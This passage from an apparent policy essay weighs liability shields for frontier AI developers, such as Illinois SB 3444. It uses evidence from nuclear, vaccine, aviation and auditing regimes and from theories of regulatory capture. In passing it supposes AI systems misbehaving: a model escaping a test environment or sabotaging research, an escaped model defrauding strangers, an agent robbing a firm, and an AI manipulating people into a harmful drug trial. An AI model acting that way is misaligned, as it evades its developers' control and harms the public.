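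The copyright safe harbor does not require platforms to search for infringing uploads, but YouTube does. In 2007, the year the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion, YouTube launched Content ID, which compares uploads with a library of copyrighted works. Google said in 2018 that it had spent more than $100 million on the system. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, a 2016 study by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, drew on interviews with platforms and found that many small ones still handled a modest number of complaints by hand. Some of these feared that the big platforms' filters would become the standard for everyone. AI developers could face the same pressure if the largest companies' safety work goes well beyond a shield's conditions. The copyright example suggests that a statute saying developers need not do more than those conditions require would only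 partly relieve that pressure. American courts have not made filtering a condition of the safe harbor, but copyright owners can still press for it in negotiations.

Small platforms could also face high legal costs even when they qualified for a shield. Veoh, a video site that competed with YouTube, took down material when owners complained and had adopted a filter of its own. Universal Music sued it in 2007. Veoh won in 2009 and again on appeal in 2011, but it was bankrupt by the time of the appeal ruling, and its founder had blamed the legal battles and the weak economy. Google fought Viacom for seven years and then settled. The safe harbor is an affirmative defense, so both companies still had years of legal costs.

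Every American platform became eligible for the safe harbor at the same time, so there is no comparison group to show how it affected competition. It probably helped new sites start, since a small company can't check every upload for copyright. YouTube's later dominance has an obvious alternative explanation, which is that a site with more videos attracts more viewers, and this leads more people to post there.

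### Doctors who follow guidelines

The medical shields were too weak to change much. In the 1990s Maine let doctors in four specialties use their compliance with approved guidelines as a defense in malpractice suits. The state later found no measurable effect on claims, settlements or insurance premiums. (Several states now offer companies a similar defense if they follow a cybersecurity standard.)

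Allen Kachalia, Alison Little and colleagues estimated in 2014 what a liability shield for doctors who followed clinical guidelines would have done in Oregon. They reviewed 266 malpractice claims from 2002 to 2009 and asked whether a guideline covered the treatment, whether the doctor had followed it, and whether a shield would have changed the result. They estimated that a shield would have changed the result in about 1 percent of the claims, or two or three cases.

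This makes sense, because a doctor who followed an accepted guideline usually had a good defense already, and one who ignored it would not have qualified for the shield. An AI shield that required only ordinary careful practice and protected only against negligence claims would have the same problem. Kachalia and colleagues thought the larger benefit might be to patients, if the promise of protection persuaded more doctors to follow guidelines. Their method can't test that, because it treats the doctors' behavior as fixed. A review of malpractice reforms that Kachalia wrote the same year with Michelle Mello and David Studdert treated guideline shields as promising but still in need of testing.

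Medicine also suits such a shield better than AI does, because many guidelines rest on trials that show which treatment works. AI developers have no comparable evidence on how to prevent a catastrophe.

### Nuclear power

The remaining shields covered whole industries, so they are better evidence of how a weaker threat of lawsuits affects safety and the number of companies. The oldest is the Price-Anderson Act. In the 1950s reactor suppliers would not go ahead without protection from liability, and insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. In 1957 Congress added $500 million of federal cover and capped liability at the combined $560 million.

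The industry has since taken over most of the cost. Each large plant now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of every large reactor in the country owe up to about $158 million per reactor, whichever plant was responsible, for a total of about $16 billion. Victims cannot collect more than that total from the companies, although Congress has committed to consider further help. In return for this limit, operators give up most of their legal defenses after a serious accident, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.

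The pool partly solves the judgment-proof problem described earlier, because the money does not depend on what the responsible company owns. It also gives each operator a financial interest in the safety of the worst-run plant. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the operators founded their own inspection body, and plants ran more safely over the following decades. But the federal regulator tightened its rules over the same period, and no large American reactor was outside the pool, so it isn't possible to tell how much the pool, the inspection body and the stricter rules each contributed.

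Economists disagree about how much the nuclear liability cap is worth. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell extrapolated from the premiums insurers charged for the first layers of cover to a worst-case accident, and estimated that the cap was worth about $22 million a year per reactor under the rules adopted in 1988. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000. For 100 reactors, those estimates come to $2.2 billion and $60 million a year. The value of a cap depends on the chance of accidents too rare for insurers to have any record of them, and the value of an AI catastrophe shield like Illinois SB 3444 would be at least as hard to estimate.

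Price-Anderson's liability shield did not attract many new companies. Four suppliers built nearly all of the large American reactors, and utilities ordered no new ones for about three decades after 1978, mainly because construction had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. The law does have lighter requirements for small operators, since reactors under 100 megawatts need less insurance and are exempt from the industry's pool.

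### Childhood vaccines

Lawsuits over injuries that parents blamed on the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough rose from nine between 1978 and 1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, according to a later Supreme Court opinion. Two of the three American makers withdrew from the market. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales, and there were shortages when it had production problems in 1984.

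The 1986 law requires families to go through a federal program before they can sue a vaccine's maker. They don't have to prove that anyone was careless. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, and the program has paid out more than $4 billion, according to Haykel. Families can reject an award and sue, but since a 2011 Supreme Court ruling they can't argue that the maker should have designed the vaccine differently.

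The tax is a good model for competition because a company that sells a tenth as many doses pays a tenth as much, whereas the cost of an AI audit does not fall in proportion to sales. The tax is also compulsory. Haykel warns that the safest AI developers might stay out of a voluntary fund to avoid paying for riskier competitors' accidents, and a tax on every seller would prevent that.

The law stopped the immediate exodus of manufacturers but did not rebuild the industry. By the pediatrician Paul Offit's count, the number of companies making vaccines for the American market fell from about 17 in 1980 to about five in 2004. Shortages of several routine childhood vaccines returned in 2001 and 2002. Mergers, low prices and the cost of meeting manufacturing standards probably explain most of the decline. It might have been worse without the law, but there is no way to check because the national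 count has no comparison group.

The evidence on research is much better. Amy Finkelstein's 2004 study *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* examined three policies that made vaccines more profitable, including the 1986 law. She compared diseases whose vaccines were affected by a policy with similar diseases that weren't. The policies led to about two and a half times as many new clinical trials for the affected diseases. The law seems to have encouraged companies to develop vaccines, but the trial counts don't show whether those companies were new or established.

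Even after a liability shield reduced the threat of lawsuits against vaccine makers, the vaccine that had prompted most of the suits was replaced by a milder one. In the 1990s American doctors switched to a whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects, which the FDA approved for infants in 1996. The shield explains little of this improvement, because Japan had used such vaccines since 1981 and the US government helped pay for the trials. The FDA also regulated vaccine makers strictly. It licenses each vaccine before anyone can sell it and can withdraw the license afterwards. Under SB 3444, no agency would do either for an AI model.

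### Suppliers of materials for medical implants

The strongest evidence that liability can do damage comes from medical implants. In the 1980s a small company, Vitek, made jaw implants that contained DuPont's Teflon. Many of them broke apart in patients' jaws, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. The patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars on its defense. DuPont and other suppliers stopped selling to companies that made permanent implants.

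Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared implants with other medical technologies before and after suppliers' liability risk jumped. Innovation in implants fell sharply relative to the other technologies, while suppliers' patenting of polymers did not change significantly. The lawsuits had little to do with most of the implants that went undeveloped, so the comparison is a credible test of the effects of liability fears further down a supply chain.

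Congress responded in 1998 with a law that lets suppliers get out of implant suits early if they met the buyer's specifications and didn't make or sell the implant. Patients can still sue the implant maker. The law probably helped, but a study of the rise in liability risk can't establish that on its own.

In AI, frontier developers resemble the suppliers, and companies that adapt their models for hospitals resemble the implant makers. A supporter of shields could argue that if developers fear medical lawsuits enough, they will stop letting start-ups use their models in medicine, so a shield for developers would help small companies. This argument is reasonable, and critics of shields seldom address it. It is strongest where a developer earns little from a risky use, as DuPont did from jaw implants. A company like OpenAI is unlikely to give up medicine entirely, because it could earn a great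 deal there, but it might drop a niche such as software for surgical robots. The argument supports a narrow shield for supplying other businesses, but not a bill like SB 3444, which covers only catastrophes.

Lawsuits seem to have a more limited effect when they target the company that made the product. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) matched lawsuits over medical devices with the products that leading device companies launched. Both the defendants and their competitors launched fewer new products in the device categories that drew lawsuits. Other categories were unaffected, and the companies didn't patent less. Fewer launches may not be a loss, because a count of launches doesn't show whether the missing devices would have helped or harmed patients.

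### Small aircraft

American companies sold about 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994. They blamed the decline on lawsuits, many of them over planes that were decades old. A 1994 law protected makers of small planes from most suits over aircraft or parts at least 18 years old, even if the maker had been negligent, and required nothing in return.

Production recovered somewhat. Cessna resumed building propeller planes, as it had promised to do if Congress changed the law. By 2000 American makers were shipping about 2,800 aircraft a year, still far below the 1978 level. *General Aviation Revitalization Act*, an online reference article, notes that average prices kept rising. The American economy boomed in the same years, so it is unclear how much of the recovery the law caused.

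In theory, the law favored established companies. Cessna had tens of thousands of old planes in the air, while a newcomer had none and would get no protection from the shield for 18 years. Yet Cirrus, which began selling its first factory-built plane in the late 1990s, went on to outsell Cessna in small propeller planes. A newcomer had no backlog of claims, and it also benefited from knowing that its liability for each plane would eventually end. A shield that favors incumbents does not always keep others out, though one successful newcomer isn't much evidence.

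The law's effect on accidents is the best-measured safety result for any of these shields. The law ended the maker's liability once a plane turned 18, so Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) compared planes older and younger than 18, before and after 1994. Tabarrok reports in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) that ending the maker's liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6 percent, which would lower a 1 percent annual chance to about 0.86 percent.

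Owners and pilots became more careful once they could no longer expect the manufacturer to pay. They retired old planes, flew less at night and filed more flight plans. Part of the safety gain came from flying less, which is itself a drawback, but accidents that pilots could have prevented fell noticeably.

An earlier study, *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews 2008), also suggests that liability had made flying more dangerous. It found that manufacturers' liability expenses rose 775 percent between 1976 and 1986. Nelson and Drews conclude that this cut sales of new planes by 90 percent, which kept pilots in older planes, and that the aging fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent. Some people instead built their own planes, which crash more often. The link between liability and sales is the weakest part of the argument, because fuel prices, a deep recession and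 a glut of used planes also hurt sales in those years.

Neither study shows that an AI shield would improve safety. Tabarrok points out that the manufacturers had built the planes decades earlier and no longer controlled them, which made it possible to isolate the owners' response. The study therefore can't show what a manufacturer does when it loses liability for a product it still controls. An AI developer can monitor, correct and withdraw its model after release, so it has much more scope to become careless.

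The victims also differ in how well they can protect themselves. A pilot who can't sue Cessna can skip a night flight, and a doctor who can't sue an AI developer can double-check the model's advice. But the building firm in the earlier example had no say in whether anyone used the agent that robbed it, and could do little beyond securing its own accounts. Of the AI bills, the aviation evidence therefore best supports the RISE Act, which covers only professional use.

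## Whether the conditions would make AI models safer

How much less careful a liability shield would make an AI developer depends on how much of its current care comes from fear of lawsuits, which nobody has measured. But economists have worked out when lawsuits make companies careful and when safety rules do it better, and their reasoning applies fairly directly to AI. The effect on safety also depends on whether the conditions require anything new and whether the people who check compliance report honestly.

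### Why safety rules and lawsuits work better together

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) names four factors that should decide between lawsuits and regulation. Lawsuits work well when companies understand their own risks better than a regulator could, can pay for the harm they do, and are likely to be sued by victims. Regulation works better when the regulator knows more or when companies can expect to avoid paying. The fourth factor is the cost of running each system, which favors lawsuits because courts act only after someone is hurt.

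Frontier AI has some features that favor liability and others that favor regulation. Developers know far more about their models than any regulator does. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that society relies on them to discover the risks because they hold most of the expertise. However, an agency with classified knowledge of weapons may be a better judge of which answers would help someone build one. No developer could pay for a large enough catastrophe, and victims who can't tell which model a criminal used can't win a suit. Shavell usually recommends combining liability and regulation in cases like this.

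His reasoning is easiest to follow through the model in Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. A company spends x on care, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as it spends more. If an accident would do h of harm, the best x for society is the one that minimizes

**x + p(x) × h**

A company that fears only lawsuits minimizes something smaller:

**x + p(x) × q × (the smaller of h and y)**

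A company spends too little on safety whenever victims are not certain to sue or the harm would exceed everything it owns. Still, a more dangerous company spends more than a safer one, up to the point where the harm exceeds its assets. A regulator that can't tell the two apart has to set the same minimum for both. When both the minimum and lawsuits apply, each company spends the larger of the minimum and the amount that the fear of lawsuits justifies.

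In Shavell's numerical example, an accident does between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the company, and each extra $10 spent on care cuts the chance of an accident by about 63 percent. Every company has $80,000 in assets, and victims sue 90 percent of the time. The best minimum to require is $70 of care. It raises spending only at the companies whose accidents would do the least harm, because the fear of lawsuits already makes the others spend more, up to about $89 at the company whose accidents would do the most.

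Now suppose the legislature keeps the $70 minimum but forbids victims to sue any company that meets it. Another dollar of care no longer saves the most dangerous company anything, so it spends $70, and an accident becomes more than six times as likely. Shavell's numbers give these results:

| | Spending by the most dangerous company | Its chance of an accident | Average cost per company, counting care and expected harm |
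|---|---|---|---|
| $70 minimum, victims can sue | $89 | 1 in 7,200 | $95 |
| $70 minimum, victims can't sue | $70 | 1 in 1,100 | $120 |
| $86 minimum, victims can't sue | $86 | 1 in 5,500 | $96 |

The last row supports the case for shields, since a regulator that sets the minimum well loses very little by giving up lawsuits. But to arrive at $86, the regulator has to know the average harm the companies could do, and nobody knows that for AI. The middle row shows the result when a legislature takes a minimum designed to work alongside lawsuits and then removes the lawsuits. Illinois SB 3444 comes close to this. One of its shortcuts accepts compliance with another state's similar law, and California wrote its law on the assumption that victims could still sue.

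A supporter could argue that lawsuits over AI catastrophes are too weak for their removal to matter. In Shavell's model, this can be true. If companies own only $60,000 and victims sue half the time, lawsuits add nothing to a well-chosen spending minimum of $86. But if the minimum is $70, the same lawsuits would make the most dangerous company spend about $80, and removing them would nearly triple its chance of an accident. So the weaker the safety condition, the more safety is lost by giving up the right to sue.

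Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, make the same criticism of shields that require only transparency or outside verification. They also warn that insurance would stop tracking risk, because insurers have no reason to study dangers their clients will never have to pay for.

American courts have long refused to treat common practice as a complete defense. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe a 1932 case over a tugboat that lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but the court found the owner at fault because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. If a shield had protected owners who followed common practice, they would have had much less reason to buy radios. AI safety is probably at a similar stage, with some useful precautions that few companies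 take yet.

### What developers already do

Anthropic and OpenAI published frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in 2024, before any American law required it. Each framework names dangerous abilities that the company tests its models for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards it plans to add as the models acquire them.

State law has since turned much of this into a duty. California and New York both require frontier developers to disclose their protocols and their precautions against misuse, as Ramakrishnan notes. Illinois SB 315 adds outside audits for the largest ones. Its duties for them make the condition in SB 3444 look very light:

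| | Condition for the SB 3444 shield | Duty under SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety document | High-level summary of seven topics | Safety framework |
| Following it | Until the model's release | No cut-off at release |
| Outside check | None needed | Annual audit from 2028 |
| Redactions | No explanation needed | Must explain those in the audit report |
| Penalty for falling short | Loss of the shield, if a disaster leads to a lawsuit | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |

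A large developer that obeys SB 315 would therefore do nothing extra to qualify for the shield. The public would give up negligence claims over catastrophes and get no new safety work from that company in return. A smaller company that trains a frontier model might have to write a fuller protocol than it otherwise would, which is a gain, but there are few such companies.

The federal RISE Act would require more, including the raters' rubrics, which companies seldom publish now. But its main standard, that model cards match those of "industry peers," follows current practice by design. It would raise careless developers to the level of the others without requiring more of the leaders, and if the leaders all published less, the standard would fall too.

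Ball wants certifiers to hold developers to a "heightened standard of care" that should exceed ordinary practice. His possible safeguards range from familiar work, such as publishing test results, to harder problems, such as securing the training data. He would also apply the standard to the whole company, including its research practices and the models it uses only internally. This could matter a lot for safety, because a model can escape from a test environment or sabotage research without ever being released. SB 3444's documents, by contrast, concern models that the company releases.

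So Ball's condition could produce much more safety work than SB 3444's. The statute would not guarantee this, because private certifiers would decide what "heightened" means and whether a developer had met that standard.

### Whether an auditor will report the truth

The best evidence on auditors who work for the companies they check comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions in three seasons a year and reports to the state regulator. On paper, the rules were strict. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed an inaccurate report could lose its certification.

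Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They took all 473 eligible plants in two regions and assigned half of them at random to a reformed system with four changes:

- The plant had to use an auditor chosen for it at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
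- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to measure the same pollutants again, with a 20 percent chance of checking any given reading.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those of the engineers.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher, and 29 percent of audits falsely reported compliance. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors presumably took none. In the reformed group, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. The same auditors reported more honestly under the new system than under the old one, so the difference didn't come from hiring better people.

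The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest plants cut the most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The experiment is unusually useful because it found a benefit to the public as well as more honest reporting. Its main weakness is that Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as one package, though they have some non-randomized evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself.

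California's SB 813 and Illinois SB 315 have milder safeguards, such as bans on fees that depend on the result. Neither stops a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one. Under Ball's plan, certifiers would compete for clients partly on cost, which is close to the system that failed in Gujarat. None of the shield proposals assigns auditors at random or pays them from a common fund.

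The pressure on an AI certifier could be stronger than in Gujarat, because there are only a few frontier developers and losing one as a client could cost the certifier a large part of its income. Ramakrishnan adds that former employees of the leading developers founded many of the main independent testing groups and still largely staff them. Some probably still own shares in those developers. The groups also depend on the developers' goodwill for access to models. A law could fix this by giving certifiers a right of access.

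Checking an AI audit is harder than checking a smokestack audit, where the engineers could repeat the reading and compare it with a legal limit. Surprise checks would catch invented results, because a second team can easily rerun an automated test on the same model. They would be less effective against an auditor who ran the tests properly but judged the safeguards too generously.

To guard against lax certifiers, Ball proposes that the government relicense them periodically and be able to revoke the license of one that ignored violations. Every developer that certifier had certified would then lose protection, which gives developers a reason to avoid a certifier with a bad reputation. But a government might hesitate to take such a drastic step, especially if the certifier's clients included two or three of the largest AI companies. Gujarat's regulator could also revoke certificates, but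 its reviews of the audit reports were mostly a formality.

Critics of the plan argue that a certifier should put up its own money, which it would forfeit for carelessness and which could help compensate victims. The sum might have to be very large. Suppose a developer pays its certifier $2 million a year, and the certifier's license is worth $20 million in future business. If the certifier rejects the developer, it loses the $2 million. If it approves the developer anyway, and there is a 1 percent chance that a disaster exposes it and ends its license, its expected loss is only $200,000. The certifier would have to put up about $180 million for the expected loss to match the fee. Few nonprofits could do that, and a large accounting firm would pass the cost on to its clients, including the small ones.

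Surprise checks would cost less. If the government rechecked one certificate in five and caught every false one, the certifier's expected loss would be $4 million without any deposit. These numbers are invented, but the comparison should hold for a wide range of numbers, because disasters are rare and a government can recheck as often as it likes.

When asked for a working example of competing private regulators, Ball cited the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies. A company can join only if it hires a private adviser, who confirms that it meets the rules, monitors it and reports breaches to the exchange. The example shows that such a system can operate, but it is weaker evidence that advisers report honestly, because they compete for business from the companies they monitor.

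### Whether the fear of lawsuits makes developers look away

Shield supporters have a good argument that lawsuits can make AI less safe. Ramakrishnan explains that a developer might prefer not to investigate its models because an investigation leaves a record. That record can help victims prove that the model caused their injury, and it can persuade a jury to add punitive damages by showing that the company knew of the danger. Makers of cars and chemicals have the same incentive, but regulators can require them to test and to report what they find. American AI developers face far fewer such requirements, and nobody else can study some of the risks they would be investigating.

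The fear of being sued can also distort how a developer releases a model, because letting anyone download it is riskier but makes its use in a crime harder to trace. When customers use a model through the company's own servers, the logs may show that a criminal used it, but victims may never find out if the criminal downloaded the model.

One suit against OpenAI shows how a safety record can help either side. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that the company rushed a chatbot to market over the objections of its safety researchers. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and points to the safety scorecard it published. A company that had done no testing would lack this defense but would also have fewer internal objections for plaintiffs to quote.

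Kierans and colleagues cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records of how a nuclear operator manages its risks can significantly reduce its liability. They think AI developers could benefit in the same way, even without a liability shield. But nuclear operators have to keep records for their regulator anyway, so they can't avoid lawsuits by staying ignorant of their risks.

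A shield that required testing and disclosure would counter developers' incentive to avoid investigating dangers, but less than its supporters hope. SB 3444 and the RISE Act both leave developers liable for recklessness, and Ball's plan does not protect recklessness, deceit or gross negligence. Plaintiffs usually prove recklessness by finding a document in which the company recognized the danger, so the records developers are most afraid to create would remain the most useful ones to victims. Removing the exception for recklessness would solve this problem, but then a developer could knowingly release a dangerous model and owe nothing. A narrower remedy would be to keep some safety investigations out of court, as most states do with hospitals' internal reviews of medical errors.

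Ramakrishnan does not propose a shield but suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for a developer that loses a suit and either had not hired independent evaluators or had failed to look for and disclose the harm. This rewards the same safety work as a shield does, while the developer keeps its reason to take further precautions. He doubts that any change to liability would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks and must give independent outsiders the power to check that they do.

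### What a negligence suit can reach

How much safety is lost under a shield also depends on what courts would do without one. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expects negligence law to have very little effect. Suppose OpenAI does all the usual testing before releasing a model, and someone then bypasses its safeguards and uses it for a huge internet scam. Weil thinks the company would probably not be liable, even if its engineers had known the safeguards were unlikely to hold. If he is right, little safety is lost under a shield that requires the usual testing and blocks only negligence claims, because the victims would probably have lost in court anyway.

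Ramakrishnan thinks Weil has misread the law. Courts can treat releasing a product as careless when no precaution would make it safe enough. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also searched for AI cases in which the developer argued that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers all said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. On this view, a shield gives up a lot, because without one a jury could hold a developer responsible for releasing a model its own testers had warned about. The suits pending against OpenAI may show who is closer to the truth.

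Weil proposes strict liability for harm from frontier models because the best known practices may not be good enough. Strict liability would give a developer a reason to hold back a model until the science improved. Developers and their customers could still go ahead whenever the benefits exceeded the expected harm.

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability gives a judgment-proof developer less reason to take care than negligence does. He imagines a possible catastrophe that would cost $200 billion and a developer worth $5 billion, which can choose among three safety programs:

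| Program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected loss if liable | Expected harm to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic program, because the advanced one costs $40 million more and saves it only $25 million. Under a negligence rule, a court might accept the advanced program as reasonable care. The developer would then avoid the whole $50 million, which is more than the program's extra cost. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to choose the comprehensive program. That doesn't follow from his numbers, because the comprehensive program costs $190 million more than the basic one and can save the developer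 at most $50 million.

The same limit applies to an optional shield, which here could lead to at most $50 million of extra safety work, though customers who insisted on certification could raise that figure. The comprehensive program would prevent $1.8 billion of expected harm, but a legislature that wanted it would have to make it compulsory. This seriously weakens the claim that shields are a good way to prevent catastrophes, because the limit is most severe for the largest ones.

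Weil would get around the limit differently, by making developers pay for near misses. He describes an AI system that can't find enough volunteers for a drug trial, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company could afford to compensate them, but the incident shows that the system might do something far worse. Weil would add punitive damages to reflect that larger risk. If there were 1,000 such warnings for every catastrophe, the damages could cover a disaster 1,000 times larger than a developer could insure against. With only ten warnings per catastrophe, he thinks the damages would probably fail. Courts would also need a way to estimate the size of a disaster that didn't happen, and nobody has one yet.

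Near misses are a good reason to be careful about liability shields for smaller harms. The building firm that lost $5 million when an agent stole from it has the kind of case Weil has in mind, and the March 2025 text of California's SB 813 would have blocked that case.

### Which harms to leave outside the shield

Ball's liability shield would not cover recklessness or harm from a company's own use of its models. If a model escaped from an OpenAI test and began defrauding strangers, he thinks the company should probably have to pay. For misuse by customers, he compares AI developers to phone companies, which owe nothing to the victims of phone scams. The comparison is weaker for a developer that can see and refuse its customers' requests, and Ball's own list of safeguards includes monitoring for illicit ones. Nuclear operators are a less favorable precedent for his plan. Kierans and colleagues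 note that these operators remain liable for harm that outsiders cause if the plant's security was inadequate.

Ball would also accept a shield that covers only harm below some limit, such as $500 million in property damage. Above the limit, the developer would get a rebuttable presumption or no protection. Critics want a compulsory and much lower limit, perhaps $50 million to $70 million, so that developers and their insurers always have money at risk.

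SB 3444 does the opposite and protects developers only when the damage is enormous. Ball's version is better for safety because a large developer has billions of dollars to lose, so a suit over a catastrophe is the biggest threat it faces under tort law, even if it could never pay in full. Weil and Arnold add that excessive litigation is least likely for extreme harms, which are rare and easy to recognize. They worry more about excessive litigation in health care, where patients are often injured even when everyone took proper care. That is a reason to prefer a narrow shield for professional tools, like the one in the RISE Act.

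Customers also have some protection that other victims lack. A hospital that has had trouble with one company's model can switch to another or demand compensation in its contract. Weil points out that people with no connection to the developer have no such influence, so without liability the developer has too little reason to protect them. Most victims of customer misuse, the harm that Ball's shield covers, have no connection to the developer.

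## Whether the shield is a case of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means regulation that serves the regulated industry instead of the public because of the industry's influence. Illinois SB 3444 came from OpenAI, and its conditions would require very little of large developers. These facts don't establish capture, because a company can propose a law in its own favor without having captured anyone, and what it wants may have nothing to do with competitors. Economists have several theories of how capture happens, and each implies something different about who will support a shield and on what terms.

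### What the theories predict

The best-known theory of regulatory capture comes from George Stigler, who also proposed the narrow definition of a barrier to entry. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that industries usually acquire their own regulation and benefit from it. Politicians need votes and money, and a small group with a lot at stake will supply both, while the public barely notices what the policy costs. In the earlier example, a shield saved one large developer $10 million a year before compliance costs. If the public lost the same amount, that would be about 3 cents a year per American, too little for most people to write to a senator about.

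Stigler thought that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. He tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railroads mainly over short distances, and he found that states where the average rail journey was shorter tended to set lower limits. For AI, the theory predicts that developers will jointly support liability shields with terms that make it harder for newcomers to enter.

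In Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), the industry never gets everything it wants. An official sets a price, p, to win as much political support as possible. Support, M(p, π), falls as the price rises, because consumers object, and increases with the industry's profit, π. The official raises the price until a further increase would lose as much support from consumers as it would gain from the industry. This price is always below the one a monopolist would choose, because profit peaks at the monopoly price, so a small cut from there barely reduces profit but still pleases consumers.

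Peltzman's model is about prices, but by analogy it predicts that a legislature will offer a partial shield and weaken it once the public starts paying attention. California's SB 813 fits this prediction fairly well. The bill first offered near-total immunity, then a presumption, and finally a rule about evidence.

Both theories treat an industry as a single group. Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) explains why one company might support a rule that costs it money. A dominant company gains if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the company's own average cost. Suppose every developer has to buy a $4 million audit each year, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for an incumbent with $2 billion in sales. If the audit drives out enough small competitors for prices to rise 1 percent, the incumbent collects about $20 million more and pays $4 million,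 ignoring any customers it loses. If prices rise only 0.1 percent, it loses $2 million. This strategy is cheaper than a price war because the incumbent never has to sell at a loss. The theory predicts that large companies will favor expensive rules and want them to be compulsory.

The economist Bruce Yandle described an alliance behind Sunday liquor laws in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists support laws that close liquor stores on Sundays because they object to drinking, and bootleggers support them because they can sell illegally while the stores are shut. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws. They may well be right about drinking, so the fact that someone profits from a law doesn't prove that the law is bad.

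The details of a rule can show who the bootlegger is. The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act pushed new power plants to install scrubbers even if they burned clean western coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, and the producers of dirty eastern coal wanted to keep their customers. For a liability shield, the theory predicts an alliance between AI safety campaigners and a company that profits from the particular safety process the bill requires.

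### What counts as proof

These theories make capture easy to allege, because almost any rule benefits some company. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), think scholars have been too quick to infer capture from the result alone. By their standard, the accuser has to do three things:

1. State what the public interest requires, in a form that other people can dispute.
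2. Show that the industry intended to change the policy and acted on that intent, strongly enough to have plausibly caused the change.
3. Show that the policy moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's interest.

They also define capture as something that happens consistently or repeatedly, so a single bad law would not be enough to show it. Carpenter adds "corrosive" capture, in which companies weaken the rules that bind them instead of building rules that keep others out. This describes a liability shield with weak conditions better than Stigler's theory does, because such a shield mainly removes an existing legal check. That check is tort law, which isn't regulation in the usual sense but serves the same purpose here.

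### Who asked for which protection

Applying this standard requires knowing what each company asked for. That is hard to tell from news reports from the autumn of 2026, which often describe a shield from injury claims and an exemption from antitrust law as one request.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the leading developers slow down together. He wrote that some forms of coordination are legally challenging and would need government support, since competitors that agree to limit what they produce can break antitrust law. *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (Wright, 2026) quotes his request to the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Such a waiver would protect the companies from charges of collusion but would not change the right of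 people injured by their models to sue.

Three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the government shouldn't give the labs "a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for," according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). He repeated the refusal on CNBC the following week, saying that the labs wanted a "liability shield" and could slow down whenever they liked (Pringle, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, 2026).

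But FedScoop sets his remarks beside Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver and OpenAI's support for a state bill, SB 3444, and neither of these seeks federal protection from injury claims. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout, a strong critic of the companies, lists their demands, including antitrust immunity, a special AI regulator and the preemption of state laws. She does not list a federal injury shield, though she thinks their real aim is freedom from tort law.

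Bessent may have known of private requests. The word "liability" may also have caused the confusion, since an antitrust exemption protects companies from one kind of liability. His argument that creators should be "liable for what they build and generate" applies much better to a request like SB 3444 than to Amodei's.

| Protection | Who publicly asked for it | What it would stop | What happened |
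|---|---|---|---|
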